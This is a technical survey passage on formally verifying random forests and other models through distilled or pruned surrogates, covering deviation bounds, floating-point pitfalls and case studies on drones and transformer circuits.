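The algorithm searches for such paths by testing which combinations of conditions the activations can express as a weighted sum, and builds the tree from them. For d features, its running time is polynomial in d, s, 1/ε, 2^r, and the sizes of the network's activations and the weights. The number of samples is polynomial in s and 1/ε but only logarithmic in d. For uniform inputs, the running time has no 2^r factor. The best known method for learning a tree from random examples alone takes time d^O(log s) and may return a much larger tree. In experiments, the algorithm extracted trees from deep networks that had learned them.

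The theorem covers neural networks, and the example shows why it doesn't automatically extend to forests. A forest's closest equivalent to activations is the list of leaves that an input reaches. Each tree in the example forest tests only one feature, so when x2 crosses 5, any weighted sum of the leaves changes by the same amount whatever x1 is. To express the path "x1 ≤ 4 and x2 ≤ 5", the sum would have to change only where x1 ≤ 4, which no choice of weights can achieve.

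### Recent methods and what they return

Many newer methods simplify forests, but only some return a single tree whose leaves give output bounds directly. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 of these newer methods in 11 simulated settings and on 67 real or standard datasets. The table groups 11 of the methods by what they produce and omits the twelfth, a plain linear model.

| Methods | Result | Basis |
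|---|---|---|
| OC-CART, CTree, MOB | One tree with a fixed value in each leaf | The forest's predictions |
| GUIDE, SLIM | One tree with a linear formula in each leaf | The forest's predictions |
| MRT | One tree with a fixed value in each leaf | A tree chosen from the forest |
| ART | One tree with a fixed value in each leaf | Splits that occur in the forest |
| inTrees | An ordered list of rules | Paths in the forest |
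| SIRUS, Node Harvest, RuleFit | A weighted set of rules, in RuleFit with linear terms | The forest's predictions |

OC-CART is the basic procedure with the training data as inputs. A tree with linear formulas is also easy to bound, because each formula reaches its minimum and maximum over a box at corners of the box. The weighted rules can overlap, so bounding their combined output again requires working out which rules can apply together.

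No method was best on every measure. For forests that predict numbers, SLIM generally reproduced the forest's predictions best. For forests that predict classes, inTrees had the best overall results, and CTree and OC-CART were useful alternatives. ART consistently gave the smallest models.

For MRT and ART, matching the forest's predictions is at most a secondary aim. MRT selects the tree with the smallest average distance to all the others, where the distance can depend on which features the trees test and how close to the root those tests are. By this measure, T1 and T2 of the example forest are identical, since each has a single test on x1, and MRT would choose one of them. T1 returns only 0 or 6, and the forest never returns either value, so T1 as the representative tree would disagree with the forest on every input.

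In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) sort the 500 trees of a forest into up to ten groups and represent each group by one tree, either taken from the forest or newly built. Averaging more representatives generally brought the predictions closer to the forest's. On real datasets, the existing trees usually matched the forest better, but the new ones had fewer leaves. Building new trees took a median of about 12 minutes, compared with less than a second for selecting existing ones, and some runs on five of the 19 datasets exceeded a 15-hour limit.

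The result is a single tree only if there is one group. If there are several, a verifier has to merge their representative trees or search them together. This may be manageable, because each newly built tree had to keep at least a tenth of the training samples in every leaf, which limited it to about ten leaves. Three such trees have at most about 1,000 path combinations.

Other methods prune an ensemble and usually leave several trees. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) started from boosted ensembles of 500 trees with about 100,000 nodes. At its strictest setting, it shrank them by a median factor of 190, with a median loss of 0.8% in R². Here R² measures accuracy on test data, not agreement with the original ensemble.

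*PINE* (2026) guarantees the same predictions as the original forest, but only in a region that resembles the data. In its toy example, pruning that preserved every prediction could only reduce 30 trees to 11, partly because it also preserved fine details in a corner without data. PINE pruned 23% more trees.

PACE, described earlier, sometimes reduces a forest to a single tree. Akkerman and colleagues applied it to forests of 25 to 100 trees of depth 2, without requiring predictions to match on inputs that were implausible or on which the forest was unsure. On the COMPAS data, the forests of 25 and 75 trees each shrank to one tree, in 10 and 23 seconds. On most other datasets, two to six trees remained. Much of the reduction came from relaxing the requirement. On the FICO credit data, a forest of 100 trees shrank to 58 when the predictions had to match everywhere and to 3 when narrow decisions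 were ignored.

Vu and Watson distill forests into a small neural network instead. Their method, SCATE, analyses which training samples tend to share leaves and trains the network on the main patterns. When limited to 10 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the forests' size, it had the best average rank among seven methods on 18 datasets. R² fell only from 0.98 to 0.94 on a dataset of diamond prices, but from 0.94 to 0.68 on one of bicycle rentals. They acknowledge that the network lacks the advantages that trees have for formal verification.

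## When does a guarantee proved for the tree hold for the forest?

A guarantee proved for a single tree also holds for the forest if the two models are equivalent. If they aren't, the proof also needs a bound on how far their outputs can differ anywhere in the region. A high rate of agreement on sampled inputs doesn't provide that bound, because it only supports a claim about how often the models disagree.

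### Equivalent trees and deployed code

An equivalent tree and its forest compute the same function, so they share every property that depends only on inputs and outputs. These include output ranges, robustness and properties that compare several inputs, such as fairness. A counterexample for the tree is also a counterexample for the forest. But if the forest was merged only inside a box of inputs, a guarantee proved for the tree doesn't apply to the forest outside that box. After post-pruning, the tree is no longer equivalent to the forest even inside the box.

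The deployed software must also calculate as the proof assumes, including how it breaks ties. One place where rounding matters is the sum of the trees' outputs. Adding 100 non-negative leaf values as 32-bit floating-point numbers changes the total by at most about 0.0006%, so a slightly wider output bound covers the error. Alternatively, the verifier can use the same number format and formula as the deployed software, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did with VoTE.

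The order of addition can matter too. For neural networks, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that bounds computed for one order can miss outputs that another order produces. A merged tree stores sums calculated in one fixed order, so bounds computed from it could miss outputs of a deployed forest that runs its trees in parallel and adds their outputs as they finish.

The other place is the comparison with a threshold, where a tiny error can have a large effect because the output jumps. In the example forest, an input with x1 = 4.0000001 lies on the ridge, but the nearest 32-bit number is 4. Software that rounds the input first therefore returns 2 or 3 instead of 4 or 5, so the claim that the output is at least 4 whenever 4 < x1 ≤ 6 fails for that software. The bound [2, 5] over the whole square still holds, because the rounded input also lies in the square and the software gives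 the correct output for it.

The ONNX documentation page *Issues when switching to float* demonstrates the problem on an example built to fail. ONNX is a format for moving trained models between software systems. In the example, the original program rescales ten features in 64-bit arithmetic and passes them to a decision tree of depth 10, while the converted version uses 32-bit numbers throughout. Their predictions on the test data differed by up to 191. When both versions rescaled in 64-bit arithmetic and switched to 32-bit numbers just before the tree, the largest difference fell to 0.00002. ONNX's *Convert a pipeline with a LightGBM regressor* describes a similar risk for LightGBM, a boosting library that calculates in 64 bits.

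A library can also mix the two formats. According to *Float, double with ONNX* (2019), scikit-learn compares 32-bit feature values with 64-bit thresholds, so a verifier that stores the thresholds as 32-bit numbers does not match it exactly. Suppose a threshold is 4.0000003. The nearest 32-bit number is about 4.0000005, and an input equal to that number would go left in the verifier but right in scikit-learn. Rounding every threshold down to the nearest 32-bit number avoids this, because no 32-bit input lies between the old threshold and the new one.

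### Adding a proved deviation

Let f be the forest and t a distilled tree. At every input,

f(x) = t(x) + ( f(x) − t(x) ).

Suppose that throughout a region R the tree's output lies between L and U, and the difference f(x) − t(x) lies between −a and b. Adding the two intervals gives, for every x in R:

L − a ≤ f(x) ≤ U + b.

The distilled tree that tests only x2 ≤ 5 returns 2 or 3. The example forest returns the same value as this tree in the left and right strips and 2 more in the middle, so the difference lies in [0, 2]. With a = 0 and b = 2, the rule gives [2 − 0, 3 + 2] = [2, 5], the forest's exact range. Using the maximum deviation of 2 for both a and b would give the wider range [0, 5].

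The rule always gives valid bounds, but they can be loose. Take a tree that returns 2 if x1 ≤ 4 and 4 otherwise. Its difference from the forest is 0 or 1 in the left and middle strips, and −2 or −1 in the right strip. The rule gives [0, 5]. The lower bound is too low because the rule adds the tree's lowest output, which occurs on the left, to the lowest difference, which occurs on the right. Applying the rule to each leaf separately gives [2, 3] for the left leaf and [2, 5] for the right leaf, which together give the exact range again.

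By the same reasoning, if the tree's output varies by at most c over a box, the forest's output varies by at most c + a + b. If the tree returns more than β + a at some input, the forest returns more than β there and so violates the bound, though it is easier to check this by running the forest on that input.

For a classifier, the tree has to store a score for each class, such as a probability or a share of the votes. Suppose that for every class the forest's score minus the tree's score lies between −a and b. The leading class can lose at most a, and any other class can gain at most b. The forest therefore predicts the same class as the tree wherever

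(tree's highest score) − (tree's second-highest score) > a + b.

With a = b = 0.1, a leaf with scores of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 passes, because the forest gives the first class at least 0.45 and the second at most 0.40. A leaf with scores of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 doesn't pass. The forest may predict another class somewhere in that leaf's box, so a verifier has to examine such boxes directly. If the tree stores only class labels, it has no score margin to allow for differences between the two models, so a proof about its predictions carries over to the forest only where the models agree on every input.

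### Why high fidelity is not enough

If the threshold of T2 in the example forest is moved from 6 to 4.01, the ridge shrinks to the strip 4 < x1 ≤ 4.01, which covers 0.1% of the square, but the forest still returns 4 or 5 there. The distilled tree that tests only x2 ≤ 5 agrees with this forest on 99.9% of uniform inputs. A sample of 1,000 such inputs misses the strip with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, in which case it shows perfect agreement. A verifier can prove that the tree never returns more than 3, but this bound doesn't hold for the forest, which can return 5.

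| Threshold of T2 | Fidelity | Chance that 1,000 samples miss the strip | Error in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 99% | 0.004% | 2 |
| 4.01 | 99.9% | 37% | 2 |
| 4.001 | 99.99% | 90% | 2 |
| 4.0001 | 99.999% | 99% | 2 |

As the strip narrows, the fidelity approaches 100% while the error in the bound stays the same. So a fidelity below 100%, however high, does not by itself limit the maximum deviation. A small average squared error does not limit it either, and in the second row that error is only 0.004.

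High fidelity does limit how often the forest can break a property. If the two models disagree with probability at most ε under some distribution of inputs, then under that distribution

P(forest breaks the property) ≤ P(tree breaks it) + ε.

The tree in the example never returns more than 3, so the forest exceeds 3 on at most 0.1% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. This doesn't bound the forest's output on every input, but it may be enough for an application that can tolerate rare errors.

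### What a sample of agreements supports

In practice ε is unknown, and a developer has to estimate it from a sample. The 3/n rule given earlier follows from the chance (1 − p)^n that n independent inputs show no disagreement, where p is the true probability of one. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives

p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 agreements and no disagreements, the developer can claim that the models disagree on at most about 0.3% of inputs. The strip above covers 0.1% of inputs, which is consistent with that claim. The method still works if there are a few disagreements, but the limit is higher. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which handles any number of disagreements, gives a limit of about 4.7/n after one disagreement in n tests and 10.5/n after five.

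The fresh inputs must also not have been used to choose the tree. If a developer tests ten distilled trees on the same sample and keeps the one that agrees best with the forest, the 5% chance of error has to cover all ten. If that tree shows no disagreements, allowing 0.5% for each tree raises the upper limit on its disagreement rate from 3/n to about 5.3/n.

The claim also applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from. Suppose that in operation x1 is uniformly distributed between 4 and 4.05. The strip then contains 20% of the inputs, and the tree with 99.9% fidelity disagrees with the forest on all of them. If an attacker chooses the inputs, no fixed distribution applies.

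### Computing the maximum deviation

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define a model's maximum deviation from a reference model that experts regard as safe. They maximize the deviation over a "certification set", which should contain every input the model might receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The set can be the whole input space or a collection of boxes around known data points.

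The maximum deviation between two trees is simple to calculate. Both trees are constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other, so a program can compare their values on each overlapping pair. A tree with L leaves and one with M leaves have at most L·M such pairs. The six-leaf equivalent tree of the original example forest and the two-leaf distilled tree have six overlapping pairs. Their differences are 0, 2 and 0 in the lower half and the same in the upper half, so the maximum deviation is 2.

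When the two models are a forest and a tree, Wei and colleagues add the tree to the graph of overlapping leaves described earlier and search the graph one tree at a time, much as Veritas does.

To find the largest value of f(x) − t(x) in the example, the search can start with the lower leaf of the distilled tree, which returns 2. The forest's trees return at most 6, 6 and 0 there, so the difference is at most 12/3 − 2 = 2. In the upper leaf it is at most 15/3 − 3 = 2. The difference equals 2 in the middle strip, so b = 2. For the smallest difference, the first estimate in the lower half is 0/3 − 2 = −2. Once the search chooses a leaf of T1, it rules out the leaf of T2 that contradicts that choice, and the estimate rises to 0. The upper half gives the same result, so a = 0.

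Wei and colleagues limited each run to two hours and used the best bounds found by then. Their printed pseudocode needs a correction for runs that stop early, because it starts the upper bound at 0 and raises it only as the search reaches new leaves. Such a run could report an upper bound below the true maximum. A valid bound also has to account for the choices the search has not yet explored.

In tests on census income data, the upper bound on the deviation between a random forest and a single tree fell as the forest gained more trees. The suggested reason is that averaging over more trees makes the forest smoother. The single tree was trained on the original data, not derived from the forest.

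Knowing where the largest deviation occurs can be as useful as knowing its size. In a mortgage example, Wei and colleagues compared an eight-leaf tree with an additive model. The additive model's predictions were most favorable relative to the tree's for applicants who had debts above 52% of their income and had requested preapproval. A lender could then decide which model was right. For a distilled tree, the location shows where another split is needed. In the running example, the largest deviation is in the middle strip, and adding the tests x1 ≤ 4 and x1 ≤ 6 in both halves removes the deviation entirely.

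### When bounding the difference is worthwhile

The difference between a forest and a tree is itself a tree ensemble:

f(x) − t(x) = ( T1(x) + … + TB(x) ) / B − t(x).

The difference between the forest and the distilled tree contains all the forest's trees and one more, so finding its exact range is as hard in general as bounding the forest. If the distilled tree has a single leaf, the two problems are identical apart from a constant. Wei and colleagues, who derive a similar rule for using a simple approximation of a model, note that bounding the deviation between the two may be no easier than the original problem. They know of no explanation method that guarantees such a bound.

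A careless bound on the difference between the forest and the tree can give a wider bound on the forest than using no tree at all. Interval addition gives [0, 5] for the example forest and [2, 3] for the distilled tree. If the two outputs are treated as independent, the bound on their difference is [−3, 3]. The transfer rule then gives [−1, 6] for the forest, which is wider than the original [0, 5].

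Using a distilled tree therefore helps little with a single question about the forest's range, but it can help when there are many questions. A program can bound the forest's output once in each leaf box of the tree and store the interval in that leaf. To answer a later question about a region, it combines the intervals of the leaves that overlap the region. The answer is valid even if the tree approximates the forest poorly, because the stored intervals bound the output of the forest itself.

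These intervals don't have to be exact. Interval addition takes one pass over the forest for each leaf of the tree, and the choice of splits determines how tight the intervals are. Splitting on x2 ≤ 5 gives [0, 4] and [1, 5], or [0, 5] overall, while splitting on x1 ≤ 4 gives the exact range, as it did for VoTE. CART splits on x2 first, so the best split for imitating the forest isn't always the best for proving bounds. If a leaf's interval is too wide, the program can split that leaf further, much as VoTE does when its quick bound is inconclusive.

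Going through the tree can also help with questions much harder than a range check, such as proofs about a controller, which have to follow its decisions over many steps. With a bound on the difference between the forest's and the tree's outputs at each input, the verifier can analyse the small tree and treat the difference as a bounded disturbance to its output. It then has to search the forest only to find the one-step bound. This works best for controllers with numerical outputs, because when a controller chooses between a few actions, one disagreement can be as large as any other.

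The maximum deviation between a tree and a forest can be useful on its own. If a regulator has approved a tree and a developer wants to replace it with a forest, a small maximum deviation is evidence that the forest behaves like the tree. Wei and colleagues give the example of medical devices in the United States, where an updated model may need evidence of "substantial equivalence" to an approved one.

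### Equal predictions for typical inputs

*PINE*, which prunes an ensemble without changing its predictions on typical inputs, combines a proof with a statistical guarantee. Its main experiments used boosted ensembles of 30 trees of depth 2. PINE produces a smaller ensemble rather than a single tree, but the same kind of guarantee could apply to a distilled tree.

The method gives each input a score that is low if its combination of feature values is common in the data. It then sets an upper limit on the score using a separate set of calibration inputs, a technique called conformal calibration. Suppose there are 999 calibration inputs and one future input from the same distribution. The future input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. If the limit is the 950th lowest calibration score, the future input will score at or below it with probability at least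 95%.

A solver then searches the region within the limit for an input on which the original and pruned ensembles disagree. If it proves that none exists, the two agree on a future input with probability at least 1 − α, where α is 5% in this example. On average over 12 datasets, pruning at α = 5% removed 44.6% of the trees, with a measured fidelity of 99.96%. At α = 80%, the guarantee covered only a fifth of future inputs, but pruning removed 67.8% of the trees and fidelity was still 99.15%.

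The guarantee doesn't extend to rare inputs outside the region. Some of these inputs are impossible in practice. For the census data, for example, the solver found that the pruned and original models disagreed on a person who had never married but was listed as a wife. Others may be the unusual cases that a safety proof has to cover. If a verifier proves a property of the pruned model's predictions, that property is guaranteed for the original model only inside the region.

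The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and it depends on future inputs following the same distribution. The solver has to finish as well, because a search that stops early without finding a disagreement doesn't rule one out. All the searches in the main experiments finished, but they took much longer with deeper trees. At α = 80%, the average time for 30 trees grew from 3.8 seconds at depth 2 to 933 seconds at depth 5.

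A developer can also choose α by measuring agreement on another held-out sample. For a target fidelity of 95%, taking the largest α that met the target on that sample removed 70.8% of the trees and gave 98.77% fidelity on test data. A stricter rule, which required a Clopper–Pearson bound to meet the target, removed 57.2% and gave 99.72%.

### Verified trees for a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) measured how well properties of distilled trees carried over to the original neural networks. The networks steer five simulated drones on a 20 × 20 grid. The drones exchange short messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps.

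They distilled each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 leaves, and the trees chose the same actions as the networks in 97.9% of held-out states. They passed the trees to PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in systems with random behaviour. Sixteen of the 18 properties met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. They simulated 10,000 episodes to check the original networks.

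| Property | Calculated from the trees | Simulated with the networks | Difference, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 ± 0.09 points |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 ± 0.26 points |
| Drones keep a minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 ± 0.29 points |
| The team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 ± 0.25 points |
| The team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 ± 0.98 points |
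| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 ± 0.68 points |

The networks did slightly better than the trees on every property in the table. The differences are small for safety, but each is larger than its margin of error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Farooq and Iqbal say the safety figures matched so well because only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when another drone was within two cells. A different network could disagree with its tree in exactly those states.

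Farooq and Iqbal also derive a worst-case bound. If a tree disagrees with the network on a share ε of states and an episode has H steps, the probability of a bad event with the network is at most the tree's probability plus H·ε. With their figures, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative, as they acknowledge. Proving that collisions stay below 1% would require ε to be at most 0.0035%, or a fidelity of at least 99.9965%. If ε is the disagreement rate for one drone, the requirement for a team of five is stricter, because any of the five could deviate first.

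The figures for the trees are also approximate. The model of each drone sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one, and it relies on estimates of the other drones' behavior from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that the resulting probabilities are safe upper limits. For seven drones, they calculate that estimation errors could raise the collision probability by as much as 1.68 percentage points, and they conclude that it would still be well below 1%. That conclusion can't be right, because an increase of 1.68 points would by itself push the probability above 1%.

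The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulations, not from the proof. It applies to random starting positions like those tested, and Farooq and Iqbal note that clustered or hostile ones could give different results.

### Surrogates for parts of a transformer

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) isolates "circuits" in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A circuit is a part of the network that performs one narrow task, and he tries to prove that a short program describes it. The two tasks are choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation and choosing the right closing bracket.

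In one experiment he fitted a small neural network, the surrogate, to the circuit's decisions and then wrote a simple program to explain them. For quotation marks, the program matched every example in the dataset, but a solver found an input on which it differs from the circuit and the surrogate. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program outputs a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the surrogate output a single one. The program's output correctly matches the opening mark, but a faithful description must also reproduce the circuit's mistakes. For brackets, the solver proved that the program and the surrogate agree on every input in a limited set.

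Somani also shows why agreement should be tested on fresh inputs. He looked for small circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 and tested each circuit he chose on prompts he had not used to select it. After each round, he added those prompts to the selection set and tested the next choice on new ones.

| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Correct decisions, quotation marks | Correct decisions, brackets |
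|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the first round, the bracket circuit was correct on all 256 selection prompts. The 3/n rule would suggest an error rate of at most 1.2%, but the circuit failed on 3.5% of the fresh prompts. The rule didn't apply because the selection had favored circuits that did well on those 256 prompts. The bracket circuit in the last row made no mistakes, but it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads (the components that pass information between words), so it hardly simplified the model.

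Somani then changed the model instead of approximating it. He replaced attention heads with short programs, adjusted their outputs, and proved that the new circuit for quotation marks makes the correct decision on 1,280 listed prompts. The proof covers only the altered model, and he keeps a known counterexample from outside the list. The proof also uses exact fractions. In his measurements, the scores that determine the decision differed by at most about 0.00000001 under the deployed arithmetic, but he did not prove a limit on this difference.
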